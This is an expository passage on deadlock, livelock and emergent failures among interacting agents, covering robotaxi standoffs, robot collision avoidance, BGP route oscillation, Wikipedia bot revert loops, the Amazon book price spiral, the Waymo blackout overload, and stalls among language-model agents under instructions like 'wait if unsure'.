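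The newer version keeps the crossing car's permission in force until that car sends a message that it has left. This protects a stalled car, but a lost message could leave the others waiting at an empty crossing, so they also use map and position data to check whether the car has gone. Casimiro and colleagues call the wait after a lost message a deadlock, as engineers often do, although the car that left is not waiting for anyone. In the terms used here, it is a communication failure that violates a progress property.

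Waiting for an overworked person is not a deadlock either, because that person is not waiting for the agent. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that during a San Francisco power cut, Waymo's driverless taxis asked for remote guidance at dark traffic lights and quickly overwhelmed the operators.

The freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described and named in 2010, can look very much like a deadlock. A robot in a crowd predicts where each pedestrian might go, and the further ahead it looks, the larger the area each might occupy. In a dense crowd these areas cover every way forward, so the robot rates all paths as unsafe and stops. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each pedestrian would not solve this, because the robot would still ignore that people make room for it.

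The robot waits for the crowd to thin out and then moves on. This isn't a true deadlock, because the people aren't waiting for the robot and walk around it. Two robots of this type can deadlock, though. If they meet in a narrow corridor, each may keep the other from finding a safe path, so that each waits for the other.

### Robotaxi standoffs

Since 2024, several videos of stationary driverless taxis have spread online labelled "standoff". Most show only the end of the event. To tell a deadlock from a breakdown or a freeze, we would need to know what each car was waiting for, which a video taken from the pavement doesn't show. The operators' logs might, but the reports on these cases don't include them.

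The best-documented case took place on 6 December 2025 in a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two Waymo cars stood against each other across the street, blocking a third that was coming downhill and residents who wanted to drive out. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that the cars were unoccupied and that the two had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The collision therefore came before the standstill, so the case is poor evidence of a flaw in the cars' rules for giving way.

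Why the third car stopped is less certain. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that it "appeared to have stopped when it sensed them", an inference from the video. If this is right, it was queueing behind an accident. Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* describes a second clip, in which a man who seems to be a Waymo employee gets into one of the cars that had touched and backs it up by hand. The other car then starts to drive itself away but soon stops again. It may have needed only room to move, or it may have been waiting for a check after the contact.

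An earlier San Francisco video looks more like a deadlock. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a clip from November 2024 with two Waymo cars behind an Amazon van. A third Waymo, facing the other way, has stopped, apparently while trying to pass the van, and a fourth is behind it. If the first two cars needed the third to clear the lane, and the third needed them to make room, there was a cycle of waiting. But this interpretation rests on a short video, and the van driver might have come back and driven off a minute later.

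Banafa, an AI expert quoted in the same article, blames over-caution in tight spots, where each vehicle acts independently to stay safe. His explanation would fit a freeze as well as a deadlock, and he did not base it on the cars' data.

Two Waymo cars stopped at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach while traffic built up behind one of them. Seconds into a 21-second video of the event, one of the cars turns right and bystanders cheer. Miami New Times reported on the video in August 2026 but could not establish when the event took place, and Waymo did not immediately reply to its questions.

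Agents in a deadlock stay there until something outside their current rules intervenes, so if nobody helped the Miami Beach cars, they were not in deadlock. They may have been slow to decide, or their software may limit how long they wait, which would make this an example of a repair that worked. The video is also compatible with a remote operator having told one of them to go.

The first widely reported standoff between three companies' cars happened in Austin, Texas. 610 KONA's *Video Captures 3 Cybertaxis in Texas Behaving Like Human Drivers* dates it to 25 October 2026, the weekend of a Formula 1 race. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a Waymo drove around a stopped Tesla Cybercab and then met a taxi from Amazon's Zoox coming the other way.

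Reports disagree about which car then backed up. In *誰會讓路？*, from the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, the Zoox backs up little by little until a parked car stops it, while the Waymo keeps closing in. But a user's post on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), cites the person who filmed the scene as saying that it was the Cybercab that reversed, moving back and forth several times without breaking the impasse. World Journal describes the cars' positions in more detail, and its version fits better with the Zoox blocking the Waymo. None of these reports includes a statement from an operator.

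World Journal also reports that the Waymo already had enough space to steer past the Zoox. If so, it could have left without waiting for the other car, so the cars were not in deadlock, and the fault lay in how the Waymo perceived or judged the scene. One online commenter guessed that it had mistaken the front of the Zoox for the back and thought it was following a car ahead. If one of the cars really did go back and forth, that would be closer to a livelock. The 凤凰网 post calls the event a decision deadlock and blames the lack of communication between the companies' cars. Such communication might well have helped, but we can't tell from the video whether its absence was the cause.

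About a week later, a passenger in another Cybercab in Austin photographed a Waymo nose to nose with it and a second Waymo right behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on the passenger's account that the first Waymo had turned right at the light into the wrong lane. The Cybercab could have left if either Waymo had moved. If both Waymos were waiting for the Cybercab to move, and neither would reverse, this was a deadlock of three cars. However, it began with a car on the wrong side of the road, so it does not show what happens when every car follows its norms.

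## Livelock, when agents keep moving and get nowhere

The two robots in the passage are in a livelock. They keep sidestepping back and forth in response to each other without getting nearer their goals, and would continue until their batteries ran out.

A simple alarm for stuck robots goes off when a robot hasn't moved for a set time, such as thirty seconds. This catches a deadlock, but robots in a livelock never stand still that long. Their battery use, distance travelled and number of completed commands also look normal. To detect a livelock, an alarm has to measure something tied to the goal, such as the closest a robot has come to its destination. If that distance hasn't improved for several minutes, the robot may be in a livelock, but it may also be taking a long detour.

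### Why the run repeats

If a system has a finite number of joint states and each one completely determines the next, a run that never ends must eventually repeat a joint state, because it runs out of new ones. From then on, it repeats the same cycle forever. The passage has 90 joint states, so two robots without memory that stay in it must repeat one by the ninetieth step. The sidestepping robots repeat a joint state after two steps.

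We can prove a livelock from a finite recording if the joint state repeats exactly once, no robot made progress in between, and nothing in the system depends on chance. A simulator can check for a repeat by storing each joint state and looking for a match.

For the test to work, the stored joint state must include everything that affects what happens next, including memory, timers and messages that have not yet arrived. For example, robots that give up after ten failed sidesteps may return to the same cells, but their count has changed, so the state has not repeated. The stored state must also leave out anything that has no effect. If it includes the timestamp from the log, no two states will match, and the test will not detect any loops.

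A repeated state can be correct behavior. For example, a robot that carries medicine from a pharmacy to a ward may return to the same state after every trip. If some agents get served on every round of the cycle and one never does, that is starvation. A cycle of a single joint state is a standstill, such as a deadlock.

If the robots make random choices, a repeat does not prove that they will loop forever, because they may choose differently the next time. One can only estimate how long they are likely to stay in the loop.

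### Robots that keep dodging each other

In the reciprocal dance, two agents trying to pass each other keep making incompatible moves. If the dance never ends, it is a livelock rather than a deadlock, because the agents are still moving. Johnson calls the dance "a sort of oscillating deadlock".

In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha explain and correct another cause of robots swinging back and forth. Many robots avoid collisions by working out a velocity obstacle, the set of all velocities that would lead to a collision if the other object kept its present speed and direction. The robot then picks a velocity outside the set, preferably one that takes it toward its goal. This works well for avoiding a rolling trolley, which keeps its speed and direction, but another robot will change course too.

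Suppose two robots are heading straight for each other and must move apart sideways at a combined speed of at least 40 centimetres per second to avoid colliding. Each assumes that the other will go straight on, so each swerves to its right at the full 40, and they move apart at 80, twice the speed they need. At the next decision, each sees that the other's swerve is enough to prevent a collision, so both turn back towards their goals and are on a collision course again.

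The solution is for each robot to make half the change in velocity needed to avoid the collision. Its new velocity is the average of its current velocity and one that would avoid the collision even if the other robot did not change its own. The table shows each robot's sideways speed, in centimetres per second, under the two rules.

| Decision | Each makes the full swerve | Each makes half the swerve |
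|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| first | 40 | 20 |
| second | 0 | 20 |
| third | 40 | 20 |

Under the half-share rule, neither robot can go back to driving straight too early. Driving straight means a sideways speed of zero, which is the average of a robot's current 20 to the right and 20 to the left. A robot that moved left at 20 would stay level with the other one and hit it, so the rule excludes zero.

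In this example, the swinging stops even if only one robot uses the half-share rule. If that robot meets one that makes full swerves, their sideways speeds vary for a few decisions and then settle at about 13 and 27, which add up to the required 40.

Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots following the half-share rule will neither collide nor swing back and forth if they pass on the same side. They also show that the robots will choose the same side if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. The smallest change that works for one robot is then equal and opposite to the smallest that works for the other. Because the robots face each other, both turn right or both turn left.

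They note that the swinging in the table is a different problem from a reciprocal dance. The robots in the table agree on a side but both swerve too far, whereas in a reciprocal dance they disagree about the side, which halving the swerve does not fix. Choosing the closest velocity usually does, but in a perfectly head-on meeting, left and right are equally close, so the robots can still choose incompatible sides.

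The agreement also breaks down in ordinary use. According to Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, a robot that always chose the velocity closest to its current one would not make progress toward its goal. In practice it has to choose the one closest to its preferred velocity, which points at the goal, so two robots with different goals may prefer different sides. The guarantee also covers only two robots, and a third can push one of them toward the wrong side. Snape and colleagues, who include two of the original method's three inventors, write that the method "frequently" leads to reciprocal dances.

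Their version discourages robots from passing on the wrong side. A robot does half the avoiding if it passes on the side its current motion favours, but all of it if it tries the other side. They tested this on small wheeled robots related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, tracked by an overhead camera, and reported smooth paths without collisions. They say the change greatly reduces oscillation, but they don't prove that it never happens.

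Poor sensing may bring the problem back. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about positions and velocities can cause reciprocal dances between drones. This is plausible because two drones that each slightly misjudge the other's position could disagree about which side is closer.

Robots that no longer oscillate can still deadlock. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* calls reciprocal velocity obstacles immune to the original oscillation, but cites a comparison of velocity-obstacle methods that found deadlocks in symmetric situations. *LIVEPOINT* is designed to detect these situations before the robots stop. It measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. If the angle is near zero, the robots are heading almost straight for each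 other, and the method changes a robot's speed.

### Networks that cannot settle on a route

The robots' loops depend on timing or on a tie between left and right, but some rules cause loops regardless of timing. The best-known example comes from internet routing.

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which routes they are using to each destination. A network's operator can rank routes by cost, contract or preference instead of always choosing the shortest. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, point out that operators define these policies with little or no global coordination. They call the problem that the networks are jointly solving the stable paths problem, which is to find a set of routes such that every network has the best one available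 to it, given what its neighbours have chosen.

Some sets of policies have no such solution. The standard example is called BAD GADGET, and *Neighbor-Specific BGP* (2009) presents a version with three networks around one destination. Each has a direct route but prefers to go through a neighbour:

- Network 1 prefers to go through network 3.
- Network 2 prefers to go through network 1.
- Network 3 prefers to go through network 2.

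No network accepts a longer detour, so network 1 can go through network 3 only while network 3 uses its own direct route. The same applies to the other networks.

Suppose all three start with their direct routes and change one at a time.

| Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 switches | through 3 | direct | direct |
| 3 switches | through 3 | direct | through 2 |
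| 1 switches | direct | direct | through 2 |
| 2 switches | direct | through 1 | through 2 |
| 3 switches | direct | through 1 | direct |
| 1 switches | through 3 | through 1 | direct |
| 2 switches | through 3 | direct | direct |

The last row is the same as the second, so the networks go through the same six changes again, and so on forever.

No other sequence would have ended better, because no set of routes is stable. Suppose there were a stable set in which network 1 goes direct. Network 2 would then go through network 1, which it prefers. Network 3 could no longer go through network 2, so it would go direct. But then network 1 would rather go through network 3, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose instead that network 1 goes through network 3, so network 3 must be going direct. Network 3 would do that only if network 2 were going through network 1. But network 1 would then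 have to be going direct, which is another contradiction.

A set of routes is stable only if direct and indirect routes alternate around the ring, which is possible with four networks but not with three. Each network's preferences are the same in both rings, so an operator who looked only at one network's ranking could not tell whether a stable set of routes exists.

Two networks that each prefer to send traffic through the other behave more like the sidestepping robots. If both switch at once, the direct route each was relying on the other to have is gone, and both switch back. A small random delay is enough to settle the pair, because once one switches first, the other keeps its direct route and neither switches again.

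Changing the order of updates can't settle BAD GADGET, because in each of the six joint states on the cycle, exactly one network would switch routes. In the other two joint states, all three networks go direct or all three go through a neighbour. From either of these, the networks enter the cycle unless all three always switch at the same moment, in which case they alternate between the two.

Data can still get through while this goes on. In every row of the table, at least one network is going direct, and traffic from the others reaches the destination through it. But the routes never stop changing, so the protocol violates the progress property that they eventually settle. It would be worse if all three switched to their neighbours at once, because a packet would then travel from network 1 to 3, then to 2, and back to 1.

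Each ranking is locally correct, since a network whose neighbours never changed their routes would pick its highest-ranked route and keep it. The example is artificial, but it shows that BGP alone can't guarantee that routes will settle. Operators who want that guarantee need further rules about which routes to prefer.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia is the best-studied place to look for livelock among working software. Volunteers run bots there that correct links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive jobs, and the site records every edit. Wikipedians call it a revert when an editor undoes someone's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. Two bots that keep reverting each other would be in a livelock.

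Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, looked for such pairs in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years and identified 1,549 bots. On English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted other bots 105 times on average, while human editors had reverted each other an average of 3 times. The bot average was 24 in the German edition and 185 in the Portuguese.

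These averages exaggerate the difference between bots and people, because bots make far more edits. As a share of their edits, bots revert less than people do. But among pairs in the English edition with at least one revert between them, 46% of bot pairs had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs.

The exchanges were also slow, typically with a month between one revert and the next, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute this to bots working through articles systematically and under limits on how fast they may edit, whereas people can watch a few favourite pages and respond within minutes. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013 many editions moved these links to a central database, Wikidata, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed the move ended the conflict they had found.

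In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker repeated the study with new data and disputed whether most of this was conflict. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. In 93.9% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that article. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit.

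Their most striking example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots over 20 days in March 2013. It was removing old language links that Wikidata had made redundant, after its operator had published the plan and the communities concerned had approved it.

Another example involves redirects, which are pages that send readers to an article under a different title. When people rename an article, old redirects may lead to another redirect instead of the article, and bots correct them. In February 2009 an editor changed the spacing in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot, Xqbot, updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor changed the title back, and another bot, DarknessBot, restored the redirect. In the data this looks like one bot undoing another's work, but both bots were running the same code, and either would have made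 the other's edit.

Here the page returned to an earlier state, but the joint state did not, because the article's title had changed in between. A revert count is based only on the text of one page, so it can't distinguish a loop from two correct responses to different circumstances. Redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots on articles.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts between bots. For the lower figure, they counted only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page, and excluded the types of edit they had found to be routine. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so they had a stake in the result, but they published their data and code.

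The two studies' figures are compatible. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocating if each bot had ever reverted the other on any article, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. Two bots that maintain redirects can easily revert each other on different articles when people rename those articles. Geiger and Halfaker's data also include the large clean-up of 2013, which raised the number of one-way reverts. Their interpretation is still more convincing, because they checked what the bots were doing.

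They also found a few true livelocks. FrescoBot shortened links that unnecessarily gave the same name twice, once as the target and once as the text to display. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics and wrote its links in that longer form. Every month or two FrescoBot shortened them, and at its next daily update Mathbot put the longer form back. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts in total, until somebody noticed and Mathbot's developer fixed it. Each bot was doing its job and would have finished if the other had not existed.

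A second dispute about the same lists was harder to end because the people disagreed too. Mathbot linked to pages that other bots had instructions to avoid, and its developer thought the links were useful. After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, editors compromised by keeping separate lists for the mathematicians' own use.

The fastest loop, in July 2016, came from a bug. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but it deleted parts of those references instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II then deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including dozens of times in four days on a single article. CyberBot II labelled its edits as rescuing sources throughout, so anyone measuring progress by those labels would have concluded that it was doing well.

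*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still reports pairs of bots that reverted each other for years without anyone noticing, and attributes this to conflicting instructions. The case of Mathbot and FrescoBot shows that this can happen, but Geiger and Halfaker's estimate is the better guide to how often it does.

### Aircraft that block each other

The names for these failures are harder to apply to agents such as aeroplanes, which can't stop and wait as a robot can. Qi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough*, analyse a problem that the Netherlands Aerospace Centre reported in tests of systems that help aircraft avoid each other. Two planes whose paths crossed would each try to get round the other, fail, and fly side by side for a long time.

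Qi and colleagues model two planes flying at the same height and at constant speed, each toward its own target. When a plane's course becomes unsafe, a safety filter changes its heading as little as possible. If the planes approach each other symmetrically, the smallest change turns them in mirror-image directions, and they end up flying in parallel. They call this blocking, and it also occurred with two other common collision avoidance methods, one of them velocity obstacles.

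Blocking usually ends by itself. Eventually one plane's target lies directly behind the other plane, and the first plane's smallest safe turn is then to the opposite side. It turns that way while the other plane keeps its course, and they pass each other. But if both planes reach this point at the same moment, both may switch sides and block each other again.

In the worst case they keep reversing their headings together and stay in the same place. Qi and colleagues call this a deadlock, which they define as an agent remaining stationary forever at a point other than its target. They reserve "livelock" for agents that move forever without arriving, such as two planes circling a shared target.

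By the definitions given above for robots and bots, the reversing planes are in a livelock. Each keeps changing its heading in response to the other instead of waiting, and the pair alternates between the same joint states. They count as stationary only because the model lets them turn almost instantly, whereas a real plane would cover some distance in each turn. The choice of name also matters when choosing an alarm, because one that checks positions would detect the reversing planes, while one that checks for changes of heading would report constant activity.

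Ordinary blocking ends, so it is neither a deadlock nor a livelock. In the model, the filter never turns a plane more than 90 degrees away from its target, so a blocked plane's distance to the target does not grow and usually shrinks, though more slowly than it should. An alarm based on the closest approach so far might therefore not go off. Comparing progress with the expected arrival time would be more useful.

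Blocking is also much more likely than deadlock. Qi and colleagues calculate a one in eight chance of blocking if the second plane's position on a circle around the first and its intended direction of flight are both uniformly random. The chance of deadlock is zero because it requires an exact alignment, though it is still possible.

They also measured how much flight time planes lose when the blocking is left to end on its own. In their remedy, one plane briefly aims at the other's current position, which makes it switch sides early. They simulated 100 encounters with targets in areas prone to blocking. The remedy cut the average flight time by 16.7% when a fixed rule decided which plane would do this, and by 21.3% when the planes chose the quicker option. These savings apply to pairs likely to block each other, not to flights in general. The model also leaves out climbing and descending,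 which real aircraft could use to get out of each other's way.

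## Unintended collective outcomes without a standstill between agents

Agents that follow their norms can surprise their designers even when none of them is waiting for another. One cause is feedback, in which each agent's action changes what the others do next and the effects build up. Another is correlated behaviour, in which many agents with the same rule respond to the same event in the same way, without reacting to one another.

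### A book for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both sellers' rules by repeatedly reloading the page (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

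Profnath presumably wanted to slightly undercut the other new copies. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since few people would pay 27% more for the same book. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy, but that its many good ratings might attract a buyer, and it could then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

Both rules are locally correct. If bordeebook's price stays at $100, profnath goes to $99.83 and stops. If profnath's price stays at $100, bordeebook goes to $127.06 and stops. When both react, each full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, which is a rise of about 27%. This is what happens to bordeebook's price if it starts at $100:

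| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 50 | $14.6 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

This price would pass the real peak of $23,698,655.93 in round 53, after seven or eight weeks at one round a day. Nobody knows the true starting price, but it makes little difference because the price doubles about every three rounds. Starting at $200 would reach the peak only three days sooner. The growth rate also fits Eisen's observations. One of the first prices he noted for bordeebook was $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds would bring it to $23.7 million.

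If one seller multiplies its rival's price by *a* and the other by *b*, each round multiplies both prices by *ab*. Prices rise without limit if *ab* is greater than 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and shrink towards zero if it is less than 1. A seller can't tell which will happen from its own factor alone. Profnath's factor of 0.9983 would lower prices by about a third of a per cent per round against a rival with the same rule, but any rival factor above about 1.0017 would make them rise.

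One could call this a livelock, since both sellers kept reacting and neither got closer to a sale. But the prices were new every day, so a program looking for a repeated joint state would never have found one. A price ceiling for just one seller would have worked better. If profnath had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, evidently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, still 1.27059 times as much. Lowering the price doesn't change either seller's factor, so unless a seller also changed its rule, the climb would have started again.

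### Cars that honked at each other

In 2024 Waymo gave its driverless taxis a feature that honks when another car reverses too close to them. ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) compares it to honking at someone who is backing out of a parking spot and hasn't seen you. In a statement on the news page *Self-driving cars*, Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli said the feature worked well in the city. The company had not expected it to go off so often in its own parking lots.

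One of these lots was next to apartment buildings in San Francisco. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the trouble began on 28 July. A livestream set up by Sophia Tung, a software engineer, showed the cars coming in to park and honking for up to an hour around 4 a.m.

heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions among the cars, which suggests feedback. But the rule, as Waymo explained it, responds to a reversing car and not to a horn. One honk could lead to another only by making a car move, for instance if a reversing car stopped, pulled forward and tried again. It isn't clear that this happened, and the noise doesn't require it. If forty cars come in and each reverses close to three others, they will set off 120 honks even if no car ever reacts to a horn.

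Waymo issued a patch to stop its cars honking at each other. According to *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)*, a livestream picked up more honking at 4 a.m. the following Saturday, and the company issued a second patch.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections.

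Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This is a sensible rule for one car at one dark signal, because the wait is usually short and a wrong guess could cause a crash.

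According to the timeline in Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports similar testimony by Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, at a city hearing in March 2026.

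Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. The figure in the filing is for stops, an average of nearly two per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both give it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

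These are the company's own figures, and they give little information about the harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one of these incidents delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

### Why one request is harmless and hundreds are not

A small calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Waymo, shows how the same request can go from harmless to disabling. Suppose 20 remote workers serve the cars in the blackout, requests arrive evenly, each request takes one worker one minute, and each car drives for five minutes between requests.

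A car on its own drives for five minutes, requests help, gets an answer within one minute, and drives on. With 120 cars on this six-minute cycle, 20 requests arrive each minute, which is the most the workers can answer. With 400 cars, the workers still give only 20 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 400 ÷ 20 = 20 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, gets help for one, and waits in the queue for the other 14.

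| Cars in the blackout | Minutes in the queue per request | Cars driving | Cars getting help | Cars in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 240 | 6 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 400 | 14 | 100 | 20 | 280 |

Beyond 120 cars, sending out more doesn't increase the number in motion. Each additional car only lengthens the queue of cars standing at intersections.

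This problem would not show up in records from ordinary days. Suppose each of the 400 cars normally asks for help once an hour, at unrelated times. The workers would then get about seven requests a minute, and more than 20 in the same minute only about once in a hundred days. A manager could reasonably conclude that 20 workers were plenty, but in the blackout the same cars would start by sending 80 requests a minute.

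Waymo's real staffing also relies on cars rarely needing help at the same time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

In the example, each of the 400 cars would still queue for four minutes per request if the staff doubled to 40. If each car sent a request only once every 20 minutes of driving, the original 20 workers could keep up. Waymo can now reduce the number of requests by marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the traffic lights are dark. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights.

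The cars did not have to react to one another to cause the overload. If half of them had vanished, the rest would still have sent requests at the same dark traffic lights. The booksellers did react to each other, so if either had stopped updating its price, the other's would have stopped changing too. A simulation with two sellers is therefore enough to reveal the price loop, but one with two cars and 20 workers would never produce a queue.

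### Cars in each other's way

Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of automated driving law, offered several possible explanations in his commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labelled them as speculation. The power cut might have knocked out wireless communication, the cars might have rejected the remote workers' advice, or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many.

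CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports the first of these as fact, stating that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Some of them may have. But Waymo blames a flood of requests, which cars without a connection couldn't have sent, so a general loss of contact is hard to reconcile with the company's account. According to the same report, Waymo also told the hearing that its system was overwhelmed.

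Smith was struck that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Suppose five cars are in line at a dark signal and a worker answers the fifth car's request. The car can't use the answer until the four in front have gone. If the answer expires before then, the car has to send another request, which makes everyone else wait longer.

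In this way, a correlated overload can become a feedback loop. Smith warns that poor handling of requests could make delays spiral well beyond what a shortage of workers would cause, though he doesn't say how. There is no evidence that Waymo's approvals expired like this. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which is consistent with Smith's suspicion about the old system.

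Robotaxis blocked intersections in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, as a crowd of more than 100,000 left a fireworks show. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. It doesn't explain why the cars stopped, so it's unclear whether the cause was another overloaded queue.

### What "emergent" means

People often call outcomes like these emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives a working definition in line with common usage: emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce or explain from their individual behaviour.

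Whether the book price was emergent depends on what "deduce" means. The climb can't be deduced from either seller's factor alone, so the price was emergent if each component must be considered separately. If all the components can be considered together, it was not emergent, because anyone who has both factors can multiply them. On this second reading, hardly anything in a deterministic simulation is emergent, since running the simulation is a way of deducing the result from the rules.

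One multiplication would have been enough to predict what happened to the book's price. Neither profnath nor bordeebook knew the other's rule at the start, but Eisen inferred both rules from a public web page within days, and the sellers could have done the same.

The overload of Waymo's remote workers is nearly as simple to calculate. The number of cars they can handle is the number of workers divided by the product of the time each request takes and the rate at which each car makes requests. Waymo could measure all three, though it would have had to guess the request rate for an outage larger than any it had seen. Smith calls the road conditions that day unusual but foreseeable, and this calculation supports his view.

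Predicting which streets would jam would have required many simulations of Waymo's cars on a map of the city. Arithmetic would not have been enough, because the jams depended on where each car was when its request went unanswered, what was behind it, and the order in which the answers came. Siebinga likewise had to run the pedestrian model to find out how often identical walkers get in each other's way.

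The honking was partly predictable. Anyone who considered a lot full of reversing cars could have predicted that cars that honk at reversing cars would honk there. How much they honk depends on the layout, the hour and how many arrive together, and the quickest way to find out is to run a simulation. Calling the result emergent doesn't settle whether Waymo should have foreseen it. According to Bonelli's statement, the surprise was how often the cars honked, which a simulation of the lot could have estimated beforehand.

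## Stalls and loops among language-model agents

Developers write many of the norms for language-model agents as ordinary sentences, such as "always reply", "ask before acting" or "wait if unsure". The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it controls when it runs, supplies the instructions and latest messages, and carries out the action specified in its output. In many systems, an agent runs when a message arrives and then does nothing until the next one.

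All three norms suit an agent that works for a person, because the person will eventually stop writing, answer the question or settle the doubt. Another agent with the same norm may do none of these things.

If two agents share a chat channel and each must reply to every message, a single greeting starts an endless exchange, because each reply triggers another. The wording varies and the transcript keeps growing, so a program that looks for a repeated joint state won't find one.

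If two agents must each ask before acting, the result depends on the software that carries their messages. Suppose the first asks whether it may delete a file, and the second responds by asking whether it may approve. If the software delivers every question as a new message, the two can keep questioning each other, which is a livelock. If it holds each agent until its own question is answered, neither runs again, which is a deadlock. A reviewer who reads only the agents' instructions can't tell which will happen.

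Two agents that wait when unsure stall silently, because neither sends a message that would start the other again. A timer doesn't necessarily help. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the timer in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents. By default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed reply, which the software hides. Two agents that each expect the other to act next could continue like this for weeks without their owners seeing an error.

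Norms written in words also leave more to the model's interpretation than norms written in code. "Wait if unsure" doesn't specify how unsure the agent has to be, so two models can both comply with it while one waits far more often. A successful test with one model is therefore weak evidence that the same instructions will work with another.

### Five copies of one model at a table

The most detailed measurements come from DPBench, in which Hasan and BusiReddyGari have copies of one language model act as the dining philosophers. A run lasts up to 30 timesteps. A philosopher can reach for the left or right chopstick, release whatever it holds, or wait. It sees its own situation and the state of its two chopsticks. The instructions define deadlock and tell the philosophers to avoid it, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share them fairly.

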